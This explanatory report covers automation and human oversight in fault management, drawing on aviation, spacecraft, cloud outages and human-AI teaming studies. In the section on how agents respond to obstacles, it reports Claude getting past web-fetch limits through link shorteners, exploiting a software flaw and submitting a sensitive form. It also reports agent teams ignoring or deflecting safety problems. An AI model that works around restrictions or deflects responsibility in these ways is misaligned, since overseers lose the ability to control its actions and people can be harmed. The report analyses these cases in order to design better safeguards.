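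A person could have made the same change, as Amazon argued, but that doesn't settle whether an experienced engineer would have. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but neither side has published error rates. The Decoder argues that the safeguards Amazon added afterwards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems, are hard to reconcile with its claim of simple user error. That objection seems weak, because requiring a second approval is reasonable whether or not user error was the cause. A second reviewer could have asked why the repair involved deleting a service that customers were using. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion even if both people had missed the danger.

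### How agents respond to obstacles

Permissions limit an agent only if they block the action, and agents sometimes look for a way around them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude. In two, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool, and it accessed data that required a token or a fee. In the other two, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

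Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the known cases minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The known incidents can't show how often Claude behaves this way, and none involved repairing a spacecraft or a power grid. But the workarounds are direct evidence that a capable agent may treat a restriction as another problem to solve.

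Persistence is often useful in fault management. If a relay sticks, good repair software looks for another way to restore power. But suppose engineers have blocked the connection to a satellite's spare regulator because they suspect the regulator is damaged. An agent may mistake the block for a stuck relay, since a command fails in both cases. If it then finds another way to connect the regulator, it defeats the purpose of the block.

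Engineers can reduce this risk by stating the reason for a refusal in the error message, so that the agent has grounds to stop. They also need to enforce the restriction somewhere the agent cannot change it, because an agent may interpret the reason correctly and still continue.

### Shared mechanisms

The accidents have four mechanisms in common, and most of the systems show more than one:

| Mechanism | Clearest case | Also present in |
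|---|---|---|
| Trust in one source | MCAS and its single sensor | Hitomi's check on the Sun's direction |
| Response code that rarely runs | Hitomi's thruster safe mode | Renewal of server leases at AWS |
| Interaction between automatic processes | The two Enactors at AWS | Hitomi's wheels, electromagnets and thrusters |
| More authority than the task needs | Kiro | MCAS's repeated activations |

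Hitomi and the 737 MAX both carried another sensor that could have exposed the error, but their designers had left it out of the decision. Adding hardware alone would not have helped. Run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor supervises a complex controller, has the same weakness if the monitor and controller rely on the same estimate. A single trusted source is also an obvious target for anyone who wants to deceive the software.

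Rarely used code is risky because a fault in it can stay hidden until the code is needed. If hidden faults arise at an average rate of λ per year, and engineers test the backup every T years and repair what they find, then the chance that it is faulty at a random moment is roughly

λT / 2

for small values. With one hidden fault every ten years on average, a yearly test leaves a 5% chance that the backup will fail when needed, and a monthly test leaves about 0.4%. But Hitomi's thruster settings became wrong in a single upload, and a test the day before would have found nothing. Engineers therefore need to test a backup after every change to it as well as at regular intervals. For thrusters, a simulator is the safer place to do this, since a test in orbit with the wrong settings could itself have set Hitomi spinning.

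Interactions are harder to test because the number of possible pairs soon becomes very large, as with outages on a power grid, and a pair may fail only when its steps happen in one particular order. A model checker can search those orders, as one did for the Remote Agent, but only if the programs are small enough. Redundancy can also add interactions. A single Enactor would have avoided this conflict at AWS, but its failure would have stopped all updates to the address records.

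Limits on what software may do automatically can prevent useful responses as well as harmful ones. Suppose a load balancer has 100 servers and may remove at most 20 of them automatically. If a faulty health check reports that 60 healthy servers have failed, 80 stay in service and customers may notice nothing. But if 60 servers really have failed, 40 of the 80 left in service are not working, and about half of all requests will fail until an engineer removes those 40.

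## How people and the software divide the work

Engineers decide in advance what the software has the authority to do by itself. For example, they might allow a load balancer to remove up to 20 servers. They need to make many such decisions for software that finds faults and plans repairs, because it may be fit to do one step alone but not the next.

### When nobody answers

Designers mostly choose among four arrangements. If both sensors on the satellite's power line read low, they would work like this:

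| Arrangement | What the software does | If the operator never replies |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Recommends the spare regulator | R stays connected |
| Acts with consent | Prepares the commands and waits for approval | R stays connected |
| Acts unless vetoed | Announces the switch, waits ten minutes, then makes it | The spare takes over |
| Acts and reports | Makes the switch, then tells the operator | The spare has already taken over |

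People use these names inconsistently. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes an experiment in which one person monitored four software agents that looked for targets. Under the setting called "veto", the agents marked each target as friendly, neutral or enemy, and the person could change the mark afterwards. This matches acting and reporting in the table. An operator who expects a waiting period before the software acts could be badly surprised.

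The last column shows what would be lost if a message went unread. In the earlier example, switching lost observations worth 10 and could save instruments worth 1,000, and the odds were 10 to 1 that R was the cause. Leaving R connected then has an expected loss of about 909, so the software should treat silence as consent. Software that proposes a switch only when switching has the lower expected loss never needs consent by its own figures. Consent is useful when those figures may be wrong or the operator has information missing from the telemetry, such as that colleagues lowered R's setting for a test.

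The division of work can also change during a mission, as the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) points out. The satellite's software might request consent while a ground station is in contact and act alone otherwise.

### Agreements and plays

A *working agreement* sets out beforehand who does which tasks, what triggers a handover and when a person may override the software. For the power line, the agreement might let the software switch off instruments at any time but require approval before disconnecting R.

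A *play* is a ready-made agreement for one kind of situation, and the operator can start it by name. *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming to an Advanced Ground Station* defines it as a plan containing goals, tasks and a way to divide those tasks.

NASA developed its plays while studying whether an airliner could fly with one pilot on board and help from the ground. *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, describes the experiments that led to them. In the first, ten two-pilot crews flew both side by side and in separate places. When apart, they were less sure who was flying and who had entered a setting, which pilots sitting together can see. In the second, 18 crews had displays showing each pilot's responsibilities. When a captain asked for help, the person on the ground concentrated on that aircraft and stopped rerouting the others.

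The researchers concluded that an operator who helps an aircraft in trouble must hand over their other aircraft. If an operator follows 30 aircraft, and each has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of needing such help in a given hour, then during an hour spent on one aircraft there is a 25% chance that at least one of the other 29 will need help too. In a third experiment, with 35 pilots, the ground operator either kept the troubled aircraft and handed over the others, or passed the troubled aircraft to a specialist who had not been following it. Performance did not differ between the two arrangements, so Battiste and colleagues suggest that airlines could choose between them on cost.

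As the ground station gained more automation, its users began to distrust it. One participant complained about the planner that ranked airports for a diversion, "I was not always sure what the tool was prioritizing". The next version had 13 plays. Brandt, Lachter and colleagues describe the one for a medical emergency in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*. When the operator calls this play, a checklist appears with the operator's tasks in white and the software's in blue, and the planner gives more weight to medical facilities and flying time. In their example, the planner recommends Cheyenne, where a trauma centre is three nautical miles from the airport. Denver is closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre is further from the airport. The operator can change the weights and run the search again.

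Four dispatchers and two pilots tried the station with and without these features, making about six diversions each time. All six preferred having them. Their confidence in their own choices averaged 7.8 on a nine-point scale with the features and 6.3 without. Of the five post-flight comparisons reported, only this one was statistically significant, and higher confidence does not show that the choices were better. The participants were still reluctant to let the planner decide for them.

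Battiste and colleagues insist that only the human should execute the final action. In *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming to an Advanced Ground Station*, however, once an operator starts a play, the agent can work out diversions and send new routes to aircraft by itself when this is safe and appropriate. A play can therefore use any of the four arrangements, and different ones for different steps.

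People who direct software through plays may still not see it as a colleague. *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies* (Tokadlı and Dorneich) reports a simulator study in which 20 pilots directed an automated co-pilot through plays. The pilots gave it as many tasks as they could and became its supervisors. They wanted it to take a fuller part in decisions, and some whose views had changed during the study still preferred a human co-pilot.

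### Shared work or separate jobs

Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, thinks designers too often divide the work function by function and leave the person to watch the result. She argues that an interdependent system, in which people and software adjust to each other, is harder to design than an independent one (Aerospace America, 2026). She thinks air traffic needs an interdependent system because it is tightly coupled, so a change in one part quickly affects the others.

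A Qantas flight in 2010 illustrates the problem with a fixed division of work. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes how an engine on an Airbus A380 broke apart after take-off from Singapore and debris damaged many other systems. The alert software listed the failures and the actions to take, and the crew spent more than 90 minutes carrying them out. The software often repeated the same instructions, even as a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. The crew eventually set the list aside and worked out what still functioned, which allowed them to plan a safe landing. Software that could take in the crew's goal might have helped them do this much sooner.

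Pritchett's other objection is about responsibility. Under US rules, the pilot in command remains responsible for the flight however much authority the software has. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, explains that this mismatch gives the responsible person a new task, which is to monitor the work they have handed over.

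Pritchett's group simulated this with a drone service delivering cookies. Five drones made 60 flights in a day, and one had a weakened battery that would eventually leave it unable to finish a flight. No monitoring method the group tried was perfectly accurate. Results depended on who had which information and when they checked, and busy team members postponed checks until it was too late. A missed check also tends to go unnoticed when nothing is wrong. Pritchett wants software to recognise its limits and ask for help, so that people don't have to discover every problem by watching.

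The case for giving people and software separate jobs is that engineers can verify them. Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, needs no dialogue with the pilot, and its designers could state exactly when it may take control. Shared control is harder to analyse, because authority may overlap, leave gaps or be transferred at the wrong moment. Neogi and colleagues report that researchers at MIT examined 101 interactions between components of aerospace systems. Systems not yet in service tended to share control in more complex ways than those already in use. The sample was not representative, but the difference is what one would expect if complex sharing is hard to certify.

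*Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews*, a simulator study, also supports giving a whole job to either the person or the software. A person and an automated pilot searched for ships together. In one version, the person had to step in to keep the aircraft from flying over enemy ships. In the other, the automated pilot avoided them by itself. The second version led to less damage and more predictable teamwork, but missions took longer. The automated pilot was also more capable in that version, so the division of work was not the only cause of the improvement.

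Separating the work of people and software seems right when a task has a clear limit and the software has all the information it needs. Pritchett's case is stronger for diagnosis and planning after several failures, when nobody knows beforehand whether people or the software will have the missing information.

### Showing the plan, the reasons and the likely outcome

People can work closely with software only if they can tell what it is doing. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory call this *transparency* and divide it into three levels. The first covers the software's goal and plan, the second its reasons, and the third the outcome it expects, including how uncertain that is. For the power line, the software would report at the first level that it intends to connect the spare. At the second it would add that both sensors read low, and at the third that observations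 will stop briefly and that the odds are about 10 to 1 that R is the cause.

In 2016 Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested these levels with people directing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended a first and a second choice of plan. Participants completed eight missions at each of three settings. One setting showed the basic plan, another added the reasons for it, and the third also added expected outcomes and uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, the first choice was wrong because the software lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent. A participant who always accepted the first choice would have been right 62.5% of the time.

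Participants performed better and trusted the software more when it was more transparent. They did not take longer to respond, and neither their own ratings nor objective measures showed a higher workload, even though extra information usually takes effort to read. However, the software was wrong so often that participants had good reason to read its explanations. An operator whose software is wrong once in 1,000 cases may stop reading them.

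Later results mostly agree. Koen van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments in 2022 and found that transparency generally improved people's awareness and performance without adding to their workload. But in another 2016 experiment, Julia Wright, Chen and colleagues found that showing reasons made participants less likely to accept bad route suggestions, while adding more details that were ambiguous made participants more likely to accept the bad suggestions again.

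The benefit may also depend on how busy people are. In an experiment by Tokadlı and Dorneich, 44 people used a software assistant to handle problems on a simulated Mars station. One version of the assistant put all its messages in a single place, and the other also showed its actions graphically across the screen. Participants solved problems faster with the simpler version when they had little to do, and with the fuller one when they were busy. They said the fuller display saved them from working out what the assistant was doing.

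### A software pilot in a three-person crew

Software with good displays can still lack the habits of a good teammate. Nancy Cooke, Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir and colleagues studied those habits with a simulated drone crew. *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* describes the task, in which a pilot, a navigator and a photographer try to photograph as many ground targets as possible in 40 minutes. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target, the pilot and photographer agree on height and speed, and the photographer reports when the picture is good. If any message is late, the aircraft may have to circle.

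An experiment published in 2018 compared 30 teams that communicated by text. The pilot was software in a third of the teams, an ordinary participant in another third, and in the rest a trained experimenter who asked for and passed on information at the right moment. Teams with the software pilot did about as well over a whole mission as teams with an ordinary participant as pilot, but handled each target less efficiently. Teams with the trained experimenter did best.

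The teams differed mainly in how they communicated. Members of all-human teams more often sent information before anyone asked for it, and they also requested more information. In teams with the software pilot, messages followed a more rigid pattern. *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry* reports that this rigidity was associated with worse performance when an unexpected obstacle arose. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of remote ship operations, attributes the lower scores for coordinated awareness to the software's failure to anticipate what others needed. Teams with the software were also worse at reorganising to deal with a new problem.

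In a further analysis of the same teams, Demir and colleagues found that ordinary human teams coordinated too loosely, while those with the trained pilot fell between the two extremes. The software pilot predates modern language models and understood only a narrow range of messages. A current model would understand far more, but it might still wait to be asked.

O'Neill and colleagues (2022) reviewed 76 articles and found that reliable, transparent software generally helped teams, but that all-human teams usually outperformed teams that combined people and software. The review left open how well this applies outside the laboratory, where teams work together for months and have more at stake. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 studies from 2015 to 2025 and still found the evidence scattered across fields that use different concepts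 and methods. An engineer designing a control room therefore has many findings to draw on, but few that other researchers have repeated in similar conditions.

### Tracing failures between two decision loops

Engineers can look for weak points in a planned team before building it. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, treat the person and the software as two loops, each of which observes, makes sense of what it has observed, decides and acts. The loops may run at very different speeds. The method has five steps:

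1. Draw both loops side by side, with the activities in each.
2. Mark every point where one side passes something to the other.
3. Ask a standard set of questions about how each exchange could fail.
4. Restate each possible failure in terms of the actual system.
5. Trace it back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Analysts ask whether people will use the software's output as the designer intended, rely on it for something else, abuse it or ignore it. They also ask how often the output is acceptable, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether the same input always gives the same result, and whether a small change in the input can change the result a lot. Other questions are how the software handles uncertainty and how well it works near the limits of the conditions it was designed for.

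Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary assistant for air traffic controllers. It is loosely based on an incident in December 2023, when an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and an overloaded controller missed a chance to land it sooner. In the example, an aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing, the controller and the software each work out where to fit it into the sequence, and the controller can use either answer.

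The analysis focuses on the moment when the controller receives the software's recommendation. The recommendation might keep changing, make no sense to the controller or take too long to understand. If it makes no sense, the controller may follow it anyway, or may ignore it and, after this has happened several times, stop reading recommendations altogether. Two possible causes of such a recommendation are unusual traffic near the limits of what the software was designed for and a sequence that changes with every small change in the data.

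The second cause has a simple remedy in some systems. Suppose the power line software recommends the spare whenever the probability that R is faulty exceeds 1%. If its estimate fluctuates between 0.9% and 1.1%, the advice could change every second. Engineers could make the recommendation appear at 1.5% and disappear only below 0.5%, a technique called hysteresis. The advice would then stay the same through small changes in the estimate, though it would sometimes appear or disappear later than the cost rule requires.

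Larwood and colleagues do not test whether their method finds failures that other analyses miss. The method also depends on what its diagram includes. In the 2003 blackout, neighbouring companies phoned FirstEnergy's operators with warnings, and a diagram showing only the operators and their alarm software would have left out those calls.

### When the team is made of AI agents

A company can also divide the work among several AI agents, perhaps one for each part of a system. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether a team of agents behaves as safely as a single agent. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all agents running the same model. The manager split the job into eight parts, and the programmers could not message one another.

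One job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but no software could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget for the test group of 100 patients covered only 14 treatments, and 28 patients had sepsis. Even software that identified every case would have had to leave half of them untreated to stay within budget.

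Single agents usually gave more weight to catching cases than teams did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models. On a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another job.

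Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to one another. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents ignored the problem, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 points to 4 once the analysis accounted for testing, discovery and attempts at repair. This is a statistical association, and it relies on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts. On the news job, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model.

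Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis job but was unreliable overall. Appointing one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the finished system and could change any file. The most reliable remedy was to appoint a safety lead and also have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work. The written requirements alone did not lead to more testing, but they seem to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts.

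These remedies address a weakness that a satellite's repair team could share. If one agent looked after R and two others looked after the sensors, each might report that its own part was working while nobody checked the voltage reaching the instruments. A lead agent could check this and would have the authority to act on what it found. But Srinivasan and colleagues studied writing tasks and software development, not live repairs. In a live repair, a mistake by an agent with authority over the whole system could affect any part of it.

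## Why people miss the software's errors and struggle to take over

Suppose a voltage regulator is wearing out and its output drops a little each month. The control software raises the regulator's setting to keep the line at 28.0 volts, so the operator sees nothing wrong. After two years the setting reaches its maximum and the voltage starts to fall. The operator now has to take over a system that has been failing for two years, and may not have switched regulators by hand since training.

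In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a failure. She wrote about chemical plants, power stations and cockpits, and her paper is still the usual starting point for explaining why people supervise software badly.

### The hard cases without the practice

Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable. But they can automate only the parts they understand, so the operator keeps the remaining parts, which tend to be rare and difficult. Bainbridge's main point is that automation also removes the routine work through which operators learned to handle the difficult parts.

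Operators lose manual skill when they spend long periods watching the software run a plant. An experienced operator can change the plant's output smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After a long period of watching, a formerly experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. If they take over during a fault, they may be unable to tell whether the fault or their own clumsy corrections caused the overshoot.

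Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from software in an emergency has to act before learning what the process is doing.

Watching for trouble is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and nobody noticed at FirstEnergy in 2003. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

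A supervisor may also be unable to judge the software's decisions. If engineers installed it because it weighs more factors than a person can, the supervisor cannot check its answer in the time available. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". She also concludes that the most successful automated systems may require the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

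She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned their skills by running plants manually, and that later generations would not have those skills. The two pilots who let Autoland land their King Air in December 2025 already knew how to fly, so they could watch it and stay ready to take over, which a person hired only to supervise Autoland could not have done.

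### More automation, harder takeovers

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant the software handled more of the steps from gathering information to acting, or did more of the work within a step. The researchers calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and each measure. A correlation of +1 means the measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell every time.

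| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |

More automation therefore helped while it worked but made breakdowns harder to handle. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare this to trees, which fall harder the taller they are. The experiments behind the averages often disagreed. Of the 11 that measured awareness, two found that it improved with more automation, and four found no effect.

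People's performance after a breakdown fell most sharply when the software went from analysing the situation to choosing the action. On the satellite, that is the step from "both sensors read low, and R is probably faulty" to "switch to the spare". In experiments that took this step, the correlation for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but that figure seems to rest on only two experiments, so its exact size means little. Still, Onnasch and colleagues plausibly suggest that people who choose the actions themselves have to keep track of the system, and that they need this knowledge when the software stops.

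Endsley's *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* gives three reasons people lose this awareness. They trust the software and look at the system less often. Automation can change or remove the information that used to reach them, as when the steady 28.0 volts hid R's decline. They also follow the work passively instead of doing it, much as a passenger may not know the way along a road they have travelled many times. As a result, they are slow to notice a problem and to work out what the software was doing. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes this as a conundrum in which making the software more reliable makes its operators less likely to take over successfully when they need to.

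### Experts in a nuclear control room

Most of the 18 experiments used students doing simplified tasks, so their results may not apply to trained crews. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear crews in a full simulator of a plant's control room. The crews' awareness rose with more automation, but the researchers found no change in workload or in how well crews handled a failure.

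Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim. The software guided crews through procedures and kept working throughout, while the failures were in the plant, such as a valve that would not close. The awareness test asked which readings were important, not what they currently were. With only eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, the experiment might also have missed a real difference. The crews' ratings suggested that they felt further removed from the process when the software did more. Wickens and colleagues still accept that the effect remains unproven in complex workplaces.

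The reply is right about what the experiment measured. But in fault management, the plant often has a fault while the software is working, and in those cases more automation did the crews no detectable harm. The trade-off matters most when the software itself goes wrong.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, software found conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close together, and moved one aircraft to a new altitude. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided what to do. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

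Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to fix the conflicts it missed. An aircraft flying at 510 knots, one of the speeds in the simulation, covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, and the students had to keep aircraft 5 miles apart. These results support the trade-off only in part, because the two groups did not differ significantly in how many missed conflicts they fixed, and the students with less automation raised more false alarms.

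### Not checking, and following bad advice

Slides from the National Academies distinguish two ways people miss the software's errors. In *complacency*, they stop monitoring the system and don't notice a failure. For example, a complacent satellite operator would not notice that the detector had stopped raising alarms. In *automation bias*, they follow the software's advice without looking at the data behind it. An operator with this bias would approve a recommendation to replace R even though sensor B read normal.

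Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated complacency about automation in a 1993 experiment. Participants supervised automation while doing other tasks. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those whose automation had constant reliability were much worse than the others at detecting its failures. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well whether reliability was constant or varied.

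This suggests that complacency is largely a way of dividing attention rather than simply laziness. An operator with three tasks will sensibly spend less time on the one that never seems to need attention. An operator with nothing else to do might monitor the software better, although Bainbridge's half-hour limit would probably still apply. Failures are also far more frequent in an experiment than in a real control room.

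The classic experiment on automation bias is in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic simulator, half of them with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Students who had the computer missed events that it didn't point out, and followed some of its recommendations when their instruments showed it was wrong. Students who had only the instruments did better.

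In *Automation*, a related study by Skitka, participants faced the same events with and without an aid. Having the aid caused the missed events, but it also modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. Whether such an aid helps overall depends on how often it is wrong and how serious each error is.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by software. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions from software made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the least experienced followed the suggestions more often.

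### Trust during a test flight

People take over when they no longer trust the software enough for what it is doing, and both how much they trust it and how much they need to can change within minutes. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) traced these changes in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*. The Canadian company Ribbit had fitted a two-seat aeroplane with software that could taxi, take off, cruise and land, and a pilot on board or on the ground could take control. The study draws on about 200 hours of tests between 2021 and 2023, with two pilots and three engineers.

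The crew needed little trust in the software while the aircraft taxied, but pilots sometimes took over because it accelerated and braked more gently than they liked. They needed much more trust during take-off, when the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the software. A sudden nose-down movement just after lift-off reduced their trust even when the movement was safe. In cruise, their trust grew slowly as the software held its course more precisely than they could. They needed the most trust during landing, when the need also rose fastest.

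On some flights, the engineers needed the aircraft to rock back and forth so they could measure its stability. Pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they flew the aircraft themselves than when the software flew it, although they knew the software had finer control.

The number of pilot takeovers would be a poor measure of the software's errors, since pilots also took over out of impatience. The results for cruise are more worrying, because long stretches of consistent performance made the crew trust the software more, and in the 1993 experiment consistent performance made people worse at noticing failures.

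The evidence is weak, however. The pilots and engineers rated their trust on a scale from 0 to 1 only after the flights, reconstructing it from video and flight data. Several of the paper's authors also work for the company that built the software. Wang and colleagues plan studies designed to measure trust from the start.

### When adding a person makes the result worse

People often defend human review by saying that a person and a machine will catch each other's mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, 2024) tested this idea against 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results below are in standard deviations, and a negative number means the combination did worse than its comparison.

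| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the more accurate of them alone. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

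Ángel Cabrera and colleagues ran experiments that used the same set-up for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%. Together they managed 69%, less than the AI alone, so people had overruled the AI too often when it was right. At identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81%, and together they reached 90%.

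This is awkward for fault management because the case for handing over a task is strongest where the software outperforms people, and a human reviewer tended to make the result worse in those cases. But the experiments measured average performance, and an operator may care more about preventing one disastrous action than about making a few more correct choices. The reviewer may also have information that the software lacks. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that tasks chosen for experiments may not represent how people use AI in practice.

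The losses came from tasks that involved choosing between fixed options. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, showed an average gain of 0.19, but there were too few experiments to rule out the possibility of no effect. People and software may therefore work together better when writing a repair plan than when approving one.

The experiments also provide little evidence about current language models. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that the classic findings about automation came from trained operators in narrow fields. Generative AI can gather information, analyse it, choose an action and specify it for users with no training, and the paper leaves open whether the old effects become stronger, weaker or different. Macnamara (2026) expects people to be especially prone to bias with AI, since many AI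 systems imitate expert judgment and people sometimes prefer an AI's information to a person's even when the AI's is less accurate.

### What a reviewer catches

In a hypothetical case, software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 4% of the 950 sound ones. The reviewer therefore stops 30 errors, misses 20, and rejects 38 sound recommendations. More than half of the reviewer's 68 rejections are mistakes.

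If the software improves until only five recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, the same reviewer does much less good:

| | 50 wrong in 1,000 | 5 wrong in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 30 | 3 |
| Errors let through | 20 | 2 |
| Sound plans discarded | 38 | about 40 |
| Sound plans discarded per error caught | 1.3 | 13 |

In the first case, review is worthwhile if missing a bad plan does at least 1.3 times as much harm as discarding a sound one. In the second, a missed bad plan has to do at least 13 times as much harm, before counting the reviewer's time. The second column probably overstates the value of review, because it assumes that a reviewer who sees one error in 200 plans stays as alert as one who sees one in 20.

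Speed makes errors much harder to catch. At the rate of the fastest tools in DASH-2, the US Air Force planning experiment, one person would have to review 6,000 options in an hour, or one every 0.6 seconds. If 5% were wrong, 300 options would be bad. Nobody can read a plan in 0.6 seconds, so the reviewer could only approve everything or reject at random. Rejecting 4% at random would remove 12 of the 300 bad options and 228 sound ones.

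A reviewer who reads only the software's top-ranked options formally approves the plan, but the software has made most of the decision.

### Which remedies work

Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the system by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. She mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched to manual control. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching general ways of solving problems instead of fixed responses to known faults.

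Practice with the software's errors also seems to help. In an experiment with 24 people, J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) exposed some participants to rare failures of a diagnostic aid during training. These participants later checked more of the data before accepting the aid's advice, though the training did not eliminate complacency. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used this kind of training, so the people in them may have been less prepared than a well-trained crew.

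Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying the software's confidence, a popular practice, made no significant difference on average, and neither did explanations. By contrast, experiments on transparency with people directing unmanned vehicles had mostly positive results.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Without that feedback, explanations were associated with a loss of 0.31 relative to the better of the person or the AI alone. With feedback, they were associated with a gain of 0.30, although the uncertainty range included zero. People may need to find out when an explanation was wrong before they can use explanations well. However,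 none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the result.

Operators of real systems often get poor feedback. If an operator approves a switch from regulator R to the spare and the line stays at 28.0 volts, nobody may ever learn whether R was faulty. Engineers could test R after the switch and send the operator the result.

A forced delay makes people wait before they see or accept the software's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other designs, one where people had to ask for the AI's advice and another where they made their own choice first. Together, the three designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than they were when shown the advice with an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so operators under pressure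 may look for ways around them. A delay is also useless for a fault that has to be fixed in milliseconds.

Asking people for their own judgment before they see the software's answer probably has the best support, provided that the answer doesn't then replace their judgment. Berger and colleagues report that combining separate human and AI judgments beats either alone by a statistically reliable margin. The combination helps when the two make different errors. If two reviewers like the one above check the 1,000 recommendations separately, and either can reject a plan, eight of the 50 errors get through instead of 20, but the number of sound plans discarded rises from 38 to about 74. If both reviewers have read the same persuasive recommendation, they will tend to miss the same errors, and more than eight will get through.

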